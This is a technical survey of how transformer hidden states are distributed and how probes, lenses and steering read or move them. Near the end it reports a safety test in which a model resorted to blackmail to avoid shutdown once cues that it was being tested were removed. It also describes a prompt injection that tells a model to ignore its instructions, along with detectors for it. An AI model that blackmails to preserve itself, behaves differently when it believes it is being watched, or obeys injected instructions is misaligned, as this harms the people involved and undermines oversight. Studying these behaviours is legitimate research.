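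Growth alone can't explain the result, since it would put the share of uphill steps near 0%, not 48%. Growth and concentration would have to cancel almost exactly at every layer, which seems unlikely. Still, a researcher could easily check this by centring the states at each layer, dividing them by the cloud's radius, and repeating the test on the differences.

Another way is to divide each update Δ into a part along the current state z and a part perpendicular to it, as *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) does. The part along z is αz, with α = Δ·z/|z|². In the expanding layer, α is 0.1 for every state and the perpendicular part is zero. For the density test, z would have to be measured from the centre of the cloud, because adding the same vector to every state can increase a state's distance from the origin without changing its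 distance from the centre.

### The density of a single text

Idealized attention moves tokens up the density of their own text, and an individual step can take a token down the density of the corpus. But the average step at a point x would still climb the corpus density if the states of each text were distributed according to that text's density and climbed it at the same rate in every text. This is because the corpus density is a mixture of the densities of all the texts, so its score at x is the average of the texts' scores at x, weighted by how likely a state at x is to come from each text.

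Quemy's test on individual positions also provides some evidence about single texts. Suppose the states of each text form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s, and the centres of the texts have standard deviation t. If every state steps toward the centre of its own text, the typical cosine between a step and the corpus score is s/√(s² + t²). This cosine is low only if the centres are far apart compared with the width of each cloud.

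They don't seem to lie far apart. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured 96 long documents in eight trained models from five families. They describe the cloud of token states in one document by two numbers. With δ for the offset between the document's mean and the mean of the other documents, and C for the covariance within the document,

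u = |δ|² ÷ √(tr C²), d = (tr C)² ÷ tr C²

Here u measures how easily one can tell the document from others, and d is the number of directions in which its tokens vary. In the later layers of the trained models, u settled near 1.08 and d near 117. These values imply that |δ|² is only about a tenth of the total variance within a document.

With t²/s² = 0.1, the expected cosine is about 0.95, but Quemy found an alignment gap of 0.05. On these assumptions, the total step does not generally move states up the density of their own text either. The comparison is rough because it combines Pythia-160M and passages of at most 128 tokens with larger models and documents of up to 16,384 tokens. Real clouds are also not Gaussian. Nor does the comparison test attention alone, since the feed-forward network could reverse an upward move made by attention.

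Song and colleagues also fitted an equation of motion to u and d. Like Quemy's equation, it includes drift and noise, but it uses one drift for all layers and all trained models, and it adds a term for momentum from the previous layer. In trained models, the momentum was about zero, and the drift pushed documents back toward the same point from every side. In 156 runs with random weights, the drift pushed them away from that point along one direction. The drift in trained models is a tendency toward a typical cloud shape. It doesn't mean that tokens move toward denser regions within the cloud, because doubling every distance in the cloud lowers the density everywhere but leaves u and d unchanged.

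Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on single texts in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*. They gave pretrained models, among them GPT-2, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OPT-66B, lists of words from one topic, such as animals or cities. They scaled every hidden state to length 1, so growth in vector length did not affect the results. Toward the middle layers the states became more evenly spread over the sphere, and toward the output they became more structured again. The interaction energy, which would rise throughout if attention behaved as in the idealized theory, fell and then rose. This agrees with the informal energy measurements in *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a forum post.

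Adibi and colleagues also prove that a transformer with weights chosen for the purpose can follow a score. Their construction runs a diffusion sampler, an algorithm that turns random noise into new samples by repeatedly moving it along the score of a smoothed density. Attention computes the weighted average of the examples in the prompt, and the feed-forward network takes the step. The construction has no normalization, and it stores each example's squared length in the input. They note that this sampler would not produce the fall and rise in energy they measured in trained models.

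## What happens when states are moved out of dense regions

The hidden states that ordinary text produces lie mostly in dense regions, so observing them can't show how a layer treats a vector from elsewhere. To test this, an experimenter overwrites the state at one layer with a vector that ordinary text rarely or never produces, runs the remaining layers, and compares the later states and the output with those of an undisturbed run. If the layers pull states toward dense regions, the displaced state should drift back toward the states ordinary text produces. Otherwise, the displacement should persist or grow.

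The output alone doesn't show which of these happened. The prediction can stay good even though the state never returns, because later layers may be unaffected by the direction of the displacement. A badly damaged prediction means that the remaining layers did not repair the state, but the damage may come from the state's new content, whether or not the state is rare. Swapping in a natural state from an unrelated text also ruins the prediction.

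### A diffusion model of one layer

Measuring how far an intervention takes a state from the natural ones requires some description of their density. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion individual states per language model. The states came from web text and from the middle layer of two Llama models, layer 7 of the one with 1 billion parameters and layer 15 of the one with 8 billion. Each training example mixes a state with Gaussian noise:

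z = (1 − t)·state + t·noise

The fraction t is a random number between 0 and 1. A network receives z and t and learns to predict the difference u = noise − state by minimizing the squared error. To generate an artificial state, one starts with pure noise at t = 1 and lowers t in small steps, each time subtracting the predicted difference times the step size.

The trained network also contains an estimate of the score. For the density of the noisy states at a given t,

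score(z) = −(z + (1 − t)·u(z)) ÷ t

When t is small, the noise blurs the density of the real states only slightly, but dividing by t magnifies the network's errors. A researcher could use this formula to repeat Quemy's test of whether steps move towards higher density, using all 2,048 or 4,096 numbers in each state instead of looking for neighbours in a projection.

Luo and colleagues checked the generated states with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means m and covariances C of two clouds:

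distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

For the 1B model, the best diffusion model scored 0.53. Two samples of real states scored 0.22, which is the floor for finite samples. States rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a sum of a few learned directions, scored 1.99. The diffusion model fit the 8B model's states less closely, scoring 5.93, compared with a floor of 2.60 and a score of 6.91 for the autoencoder.

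The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian cloud with the right mean and covariance would also reach the floor, even if the real density has peaks and bends that the Gaussian lacks. Luo and colleagues also plotted real and generated states along the two leading directions and found them hard to tell apart, but the same was true of the autoencoder's reconstructions.

Putting the reconstructions back into the language model is a stricter test. Luo and colleagues mixed the 8B model's states half and half with noise, removed the noise in 20 steps, and inserted the results at every position except special tokens. The language model's loss rose by 0.051, or about 5% in perplexity. With the autoencoder's reconstructions, it rose by 0.198, or about 22%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's states lie farther from natural ones. The difference could also come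 from how much information each method keeps about the original state, since a half-noised vector of 4,096 numbers can still identify the original closely.

#### Pulling steered states back

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output, for example to make a text more positive. Strong steering often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues tested whether the diffusion model could prevent this. They added the steering vector, mixed the result half and half with noise, and used the diffusion model to remove the noise as before. The diffusion model was trained only on natural states, so removing the noise tends to move a steered state toward the natural distribution.

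Denoising the states after steering improved fluency when steering along 500 of the autoencoder's directions, toward character traits, and toward positive or negative sentiment. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average state. In one example, the 8B model with sentiment steering alone continued "as a young child," by repeating a sentence about being a very good student. With stronger steering followed by denoising, it wrote a sentence about a child fascinated by a story.

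Denoising may cancel part of the added vector, which would improve fluency simply by weakening the steering. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the steering strength and compared the trade-off between fluency and concept strength with and without denoising. At the same level of fluency, the denoised states expressed the intended concept more strongly. Leaving the dense region thus seems to cause some of the damage, and later layers evidently don't repair all of it.

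It is less clear how accurately this correction needs to model the density. Diffusion models trained with more computing power steered better, which suggests that accuracy matters, but they may have improved partly by matching the mean and covariance of the hidden states more closely. A good control would be to denoise with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, which is a simple linear operation.

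The results also concern one layer and one position at a time, so they don't show which paths through the layers are common. Luo and colleagues trained another diffusion model on all 16 layers of the 1B model, with the layer number as an extra input, but it still learned each layer's density separately. It also fitted the middle layer slightly less well than a model specialized for that layer (0.66 against 0.55). To see why separate densities aren't enough, suppose the states at two successive layers are −1 or 1 equally often, and the layer between them flips the sign. No state stays at 1, but the two densities don't rule out that path because both values are common at both layers.

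### Curves through concept averages

A path between two natural states can also pass through a sparse region. If the weekdays were evenly spaced on their circle in the space of hidden states, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would lie near the centre, between 0.8 and 1.2 radii from every weekday. The shorter path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

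Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between hidden states at layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the states to 64 directions, averaged them by correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in their natural order. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's state with 50 successive points along either the straight line or the curve and recorded the predicted probabilities.

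Probability moved steadily from one answer to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some of it went to unrelated words. To measure how far the outputs strayed from natural ones, the researchers fitted a second curve through the average natural outputs and computed each output's distance from it as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), where p and q are the two probability distributions being compared.

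They also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the curve of natural outputs, searched for hidden states that would produce it, and measured how closely those states followed the curve of average states.

| Concept | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | Match with the state curve (R²), straight line | Match with the state curve (R²), states found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
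| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The ratios between the output distances are easier to interpret than the distances themselves. Each distance is defined as an average along the path, and a value of 5.21 means that two distributions overlap by only about 0.5%. So either the curved path for ages also produces very unnatural outputs, or the published values use a different scale.

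Part of the curve's advantage comes from how it is constructed. Between Monday and Thursday, it passes through the average state for Tuesday, where the model answers "Tuesday" as expected. The reverse test avoids this problem because its search uses only the outputs. Its results support a connection between how the states and the answers are arranged, though a weaker one for ages.

Neither test measures density. Wurgaft and colleagues define path length so that paths through sparse regions count as longer, but their experiments use the fitted curve as a proxy for density. The average of a group of states also isn't a typical member of the group, since in 64 dimensions almost all states can lie far from the point where the density peaks. The curve may therefore follow the peaks of the density through regions where natural states hardly ever occur.

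In a follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) found paths without using concept averages. They trained a network to map hidden states to a space where distances match the distances between the model's outputs, and derived paths from that space. For weekdays and months, these paths kept the outputs closer to natural ones than both the straight line and the fitted curve did, by factors of 12 and 2.4. For letters and ages, they did worse. So paths can produce natural outputs without following the averages, and sometimes do better than paths that follow them. The new paths may still run through dense regions, because the network learned from natural states. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering, not that the states lie on a true smooth surface.

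### States that no prompt produces exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce the same hidden state as steering does. They prove that, with probability 1, none can. The proof requires three conditions:

- The activation functions are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series, as tanh and GELU do.
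- The initial weights come from a distribution with a nonzero density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps.

One version of the theorem covers random steering vectors. Another covers the most common kind, the difference between the average states of two sets of prompts, provided each set contains at least two prompts. A third covers a vector chosen to make a steered state match a natural one. This vector can produce a match at one position, but the states at the next position will differ with probability 1.

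Texts can produce only a countable set of states. The proof relies on this fact, which Schulte and Rügamer also used against estimates of dimension. A countable set has zero volume. For any two prompts, the set of weights that make a steered state of one exactly equal a natural state of the other also has zero volume, so random initial weights have zero probability of falling in it.

The theorem doesn't limit how far steered states can be from natural ones. Suppose the natural states are the multiples of 0.001 on a line. If a random number is added to one of them, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero, yet the result is always within 0.0005 of a natural state. The theorem also applies to a steering vector a billionth as long as the state, which is unlikely to move the state out of a dense region. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. They also assume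 exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

Their experiments give some evidence about how far steered states lie from natural ones. In three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried every vocabulary token at each position and compared the resulting natural states with the steered one. The same search recovered the original prompt from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token because even the closest natural state was far away. However, the first position has only one natural state per vocabulary token, while later positions in a corpus have a far larger variety. Comparing steered states with that larger population would give better evidence about density.

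### Whether displaced states return

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) displaced states in Llama 3.1 8B and followed them through the later layers. They took states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages, pooled across all layers, and found the two directions along which these varied most. They then laid a grid, typically of 10 by 10 points, over the plane defined by these directions. Using the single prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", they replaced the state entering layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with each grid point in turn.

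States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back fairly close to the undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 ended up even farther away. Yet the paper's abstract places the "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers. In a conference abstract with the same title, Fernando and Guitchounts report preliminary results showing a pull toward the original states at layers 0 and 7, and flows in other directions at later layers. The two accounts agree on a return only at layer 7.

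The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence against a return, because only one block remained to correct the state. At the other layers, a return could have causes unrelated to density. If the experiment replaced the state only at the last position, attention could have copied information about the original text back from earlier positions. The state would then return to this prompt's original path, whether or not that path was in a dense region.

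The replacement is also more drastic than a shift within the plane. A grid point specifies only two coordinates, and the method sets the other 4,094 to their average over all passages and layers, which removes most of what was specific to the prompt. A path that returns within the plane may still be far from the original in the other directions. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping states between texts.

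Smaller displacements could reveal plateaus, regions around natural states where a displacement hardly changes the output. For a very small displacement, the KL divergence between the original and new predictions grows with the square of the distance. On a plateau, the divergence would stay close to zero over a longer distance, then rise steeply at the edge. The experiment needs artificial starting states for comparison, because a model that is insensitive everywhere would also show plateaus around natural states. Plateaus that occurred only around natural states would suggest that the layers correct small departures from dense regions.

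### States that still lead to a good prediction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, define a set of hidden states by loss instead of density. Let X be the hidden states at all positions of a text at some layer, and let L(X) be the loss at the last position when the remaining blocks run on X. The low-loss set contains every X for which L(X) is at most some small number ε.

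They prove that near a natural X with low loss, the curvature of L is approximately

K = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to X, after subtracting the average score. The approximation improves as the loss gets smaller. Where the slope of L is negligible, the width of the low-loss set along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ. The set is therefore 100 times as wide along a direction with λ = 0.01 as along one with λ = 100. The paper compares the set to a tube that is thin in the directions that affect the prediction and thick in the others.

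Counting dimensions shows that many directions must be thick. For a text of 100 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each state, X contains 409,600 numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, J has a rank of at most 49,999, so at least 87% of the directions have no first-order effect on the prediction. In practice, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the effective number of sensitive directions was even smaller, far below the width of a single state. At almost every layer, moving states along the most sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than moving them equally far in the remaining directions, and the gap usually widened toward the output.

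The response depends on direction even for small displacements, so these insensitive directions don't form a plateau, which would be flat in every direction up to some distance. The tube is also only a rough picture for the ordinary next-token loss. In direct tests, the slope of that loss mattered much more than its curvature, so the natural state isn't at a local minimum and some displacements improve the prediction.

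The low-loss set can extend far outside the dense region. The clearest case is the final layer, where the prediction at the last position depends only on the state at that position. Replacing the final states at all earlier positions with arbitrary vectors would not change this prediction, even though no text produces such states. In the middle of the network, moving a state far along an insensitive direction usually has some effect, because normalization then shrinks the rest of the state. But a moderate move can make a state very rare while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

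Dense regions also contain states that lead to a high loss. If the state at the end of "The capital of France is" were replaced with a typical one from a chemistry textbook, the new state might be common, but it probably wouldn't lead to "Paris". Even an unmodified state has a high loss if the next word is surprising. Which states give a low loss depends on the next word, unlike the density of states at a layer over a corpus.

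Training creates some overlap between the low-loss set and the regions where natural states are dense, because it lowers the loss on the states that ordinary text produces. It doesn't directly constrain what the layers do with other states, so there is no reason for the low-loss set to end where natural states become rare. This makes the steering results harder to interpret, since a steering vector can do damage by moving a state into a sparse region or by moving it along a sensitive direction. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing displacements that end in regions of different density but have the same change in output predicted by K. If the displacements into sparser regions did more damage, that would be evidence that rarity itself matters.

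## Probing and reading features at intermediate layers

Researchers read intermediate hidden states with probes and lenses. A probe is a small model that learns to predict from a hidden state one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe computes w·h + c, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, and c is a learned offset. A lens turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and needs no labels.

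A linear probe trained and used at the same layer works wherever the property lies along a direction, however nonlinear the steps between layers are, because it never relates one layer to another. Lenses depend more on linearity between layers. They read a middle state with the matrix that the model applies to its final state, so they have to replace the layers in between with something simple.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

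To predict the next token, a transformer normalizes the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives one score per token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operations to the state h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The final state is h plus the outputs of all later blocks, so the lens in effect sets those outputs to zero. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily from layer to layer toward the model's final answer.

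Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed on several models, including BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token at more than half of the layers. The logit lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ from each other by 0.0068 bits.

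They give two reasons for these failures. The outputs of the later blocks don't average to zero, so leaving them out gives the unembedding matrix vectors unlike those it normally receives. The directions in which states vary most also change with depth, and a few very large coordinates appear at some layers but not at others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

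tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

A starts as the identity matrix. Training runs ordinary text through the unchanged model and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Yom Din and colleagues instead fitted their matrices to the final hidden state. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens.

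A lens could predict well by using correlations that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly influenced the lens's prediction also strongly influenced the model's.

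### Reading a state through an average derivative

The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, which is a drawback for anyone looking for intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained map with an average derivative. They work at the AI company Anthropic and studied mainly its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens maps a state to words as follows:

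1. Run 1,000 passages of 128 tokens through the model. For each position and layer, compute how a small change in the state would change the final states at that position and all later ones.
2. Average these Jacobians over positions and passages, which gives one matrix J per layer.
3. Multiply the state by J, normalize the result and multiply it by W.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

The reading is therefore softmax(W · norm(Jh)), and setting J to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly if the state makes the model more likely to say it at some point, even if not next. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a position inside the word "crookedly", the top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine", and then "seven" in deeper layers. Only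 the last few layers gave the rest of "crookedly".

The method extends work by Hernandez and colleagues (2023), who, as Gurnee and colleagues recount, averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples of a single relation. The map for "plays instrument", for example, takes the state for "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Choosing one relation fixes much of the context, so a good fit there doesn't imply that one matrix works across all contexts. Golden's frozen matrices are even more specific, since each one fits only a single text.

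#### Comparing the lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the network's depth, and "Mars" and "red" at later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward and ranked "Mars" lower.

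The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concepts best in all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. The comparison counted a concept as recovered if it ranked highly at any layer, which favours a lens whose output changes with depth. But this scoring rule can't explain the intervention results. On tasks with several reasoning steps, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either of the other lenses' directions.

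The tuned lens, however, was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when a model's answer stops changing, while the other two are better for finding intermediate steps.

A lens may predict well while using little information from the hidden state. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and without the offset its output was almost the same as the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every state, so the tuned lens's advantage at these layers probably reflected how common each token is. None of the lenses gave meaningful lists of words at these depths. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the average derivative doesn't recover it.

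#### A failed replication

The evidence for the Jacobian lens comes mostly from Anthropic's own large models. A LessWrong post titled *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found it roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, measured by the median rank of the target token. In one version, only nine tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The post attributes this to two of GPT-2's very large coordinates. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, which suggests a few extreme Jacobians had dominated the average.

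In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference. The two results are compatible if the lens needs a larger model, or if GPT-2 needs an average that is less sensitive to extreme values. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how well their findings apply to smaller models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a later collection of files from other researchers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides lenses fitted to eight models and includes a variant that changes how derivatives pass backward through the network.

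### A property that becomes readable one layer later

None of these lenses can read a property that a later block still has to compute with a nonlinear operation, because each lens replaces the later layers with something that can't perform that operation.

| Tool | Reading of the state h | In place of the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at its own layer | w·h + c | nothing needed |
| Logit lens | softmax(W · norm(h)) | no change to the state |
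| Tuned lens | softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)) | one affine map per layer, fitted to the final predictions |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W · norm(Jh)) | one matrix per layer, the average of many derivatives |

XOR is the simplest example. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are written as signs s₁ and s₂, each either −1 or 1, reading XOR means reading the product s₁s₂. If a hidden state stores the two signs along two directions, an affine readout a·s₁ + b·s₂ + c would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is impossible because the readout's values add up to 2c for each pair, and 2c can't be both positive and negative. When all four combinations are equally common, the best least-squares fit to the product sets a, b and c to zero and explains none of the variance.

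A feed-forward network with two hidden units can compute the product exactly:

s₁s₂ = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) + ReLU(−s₁ − s₂) − 1

If the signs agree, one of the units outputs 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1. After the block writes this result along a new direction, a linear probe can read it without error. A researcher who trained linear probes before and after the block might conclude that the block added the information, but the hidden state already contained it in another form.

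A tuned lens placed before the block can do no better than a constant guess. The Jacobian lens also fails, because the derivative with respect to either sign is 1 at (1, 1), −1 at (−1, −1) and, by the usual convention, 0 elsewhere, so it averages to zero. Averaging the states also removes the information about the product. The mean state is (0, 0) whether the product is 1 or −1, so a probe built from the difference between the two means has no direction. Quemy measured a less extreme version of this effect, with a non-affine share of about 17% for individual states and 3% for averages.

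#### XOR in a trained transformer

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the XOR of its own current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. In models that had learned the rule, linear probes could partly decode the neighbours' values after the first layer. Probe accuracy for the XOR stayed at chance until after the second layer, where it reached 98.4%.

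Before the first layer, no probe can read the XOR from a cell's state, because the state contains only that cell's value. After the first layer, a linear probe still fails. Attention has brought in some information about the neighbours, but the model has not yet combined it into a form that a linear probe can read.

Gray also proves that a single block can compute any rule on three cells. Attention copies the neighbours' values into the state, and the feed-forward network has one hidden unit for each of the eight possible patterns. With the values written as 1 or −1, the unit for the pattern (1, −1, 1) computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − 2), which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other seven. An output weight of 1 or −1 on each unit then gives the right answer for its pattern. The trained models still spread the computation over two layers, so the depth at which a probe first succeeds depends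 on the learned weights as well as on what a block can compute.

Gray also tested nonlinear readouts in the same experiments. Gray gave the transformers no direct feedback on one of the eight patterns, then checked whether standard nonlinear classifiers trained without that pattern could predict its output. They scored 0% when given the three input values. Changing any one value flips the XOR, so the most similar training examples all have the opposite answer. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 100% on the patterns it had trained on and at most 0.4% on the missing one. Random forests given the transformers' hidden states after both layers scored 94% to 100% on the missing pattern, while nearest-neighbour classifiers scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. A nonlinear probe can therefore fit every combination in its training data without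 following the rule that connects them.

### Carrying a probe to another layer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe with weights w at one layer and wants to use it one layer earlier. At the later layer, it reads

w·h_next = w·h + w·f(h, context)

Applying w unchanged to the earlier state drops the whole second term. An affine map fitted between the layers recovers the part of that term that an affine function of h can predict. It misses the remaining part, whether that part comes from nonlinearity or from context.

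Even when the non-affine share of the whole step is small, the loss for a particular property can be large. If a 768-dimensional step has equal variance in every direction, a single wholly nonlinear direction accounts for only 0.13% of the total variance. A probe for a property along that direction would still lose everything the block added there.

A carried probe can fail because of context even if every layer is linear in the current state. Lee and colleagues describe how, in some models, the days of the week lie on a circle. Suppose a layer answers "What day is k days after Monday?" by rotating this circle by k sevenths of a turn. For any fixed k, this rotation is linear. But if all seven values of k are equally common, the rotations average to the zero matrix, so the best single linear map would discard the weekday completely, and a Jacobian lens would average it away too.

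Circular features also need more than one direction. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, a separate linear probe can pick out each day. But a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, explains only 66% of the variance because the seventh day lies next to the first. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge related limits of the Jacobian lens. It has one direction per token, so the concept "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

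Neighbouring layers are often similar enough for a lens to transfer. Belrose and colleagues took the tuned lens for each layer of Pythia 12B, applied it at the other layers and measured how much its prediction loss rose. The rise was small between nearby layers and tended to be larger where the covariances of the hidden states were less similar (the rank correlation between loss increase and covariance similarity was −0.78). Moving a lens from a layer with very large coordinates to one without them raised the loss more than the reverse. These results are averages over all predictions, so a probe for one property could still fail to transfer between adjacent layers, as a probe for XOR does.

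A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, where it did almost as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

### Information that is present but hard to read

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a GPT-style transformer gives different prompts different final states at the last token. Its conditions are nearly the same as those of Mishra and colleagues' theorem on steered states.

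Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the states coincide, and they prove that gradient descent preserves this property. Rounding the numbers or giving two tokens identical embeddings can break the guarantee.

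Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Given the states at all positions of one layer, they could recover the whole prompt by searching token by token. They leave to future work an efficient way to recover it from the state at the last position alone.

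In principle, then, the last state determines every property of the prompt, including properties the model has no use for, such as whether the number of letters is even. A flexible enough probe with enough data could learn any of them, so high accuracy from a nonlinear probe is weak evidence that the model uses a property. Linear readability is more informative because a later block could read the property with a single weighted sum. An experimenter still has to intervene on the probe's direction to find out whether any block does. The theorem also guarantees only that states differ, and the difference may be too small, say 0.001, to survive noise.

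A lens can also miss a property the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the Jacobian lens's readings of the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, related words appeared at three positions.

The parts of a state that matter for a model's output may also be small. Gurnee and colleagues took the direction for a concept and separated out the component that could be built from 16 of the lens's directions. This component held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Some advantage is expected because the lens selects directions by their average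 effect on output, but the difference is large for such a small share of the variance.

They also used the lens for safety testing. In one scenario, the model discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not show up in the lens.

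### Rare and unnatural states

A probe's accuracy on held-out text doesn't show how the probe behaves on states that text never produces. Suppose two coordinates are equal in every natural state. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then agree on all ordinary text. If an experimenter adds 1 to the first coordinate only, their readings change by 1, 0 and 0.5, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of them. Steering vectors, ablations and fitted maps can all produce states that text never does. In one test, Belrose and colleagues tried to limit the problem by replacing part of a state with the same part of a state from another text, so that each part was natural, although the combination may not have been.

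Rare tokens pose a milder version of the problem. In Quemy's data, tokens in sparse regions tended to stay in them at every layer, so choosing another layer might not help. Some of this sparsity is noise from averaging, but a probe also has few training examples near a rare token's states. Overall accuracy depends mostly on common tokens, so it can hide the probe's failures on rare ones.

Low density can be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answer is correct. Belrose and colleagues tested ways to detect prompt injections, using a message that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. One detector used a variant of the distance between a middle-layer state and a Gaussian fitted to normal states. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the injection cut the model's accuracy from 67.1% to zero, and the detector scored 1.00, where 0.5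 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 24.7%, and the detector scored only 0.57. A detector based on the tuned lens's predictions at every layer scored up to 0.81 there. Both the normal states and the 43.5% accuracy came from prompts without an injection, so the model got more than half of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong on the kind of prompt that defined normal.

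### Checks for probes and lenses

Published experiments directly support these checks:

- Train a new probe at each layer and compare it with one carried over from another layer. The difference in accuracy measures what the carried probe loses. Belrose and colleagues found that this loss varied with the distance between layers and with how much their covariances differed.
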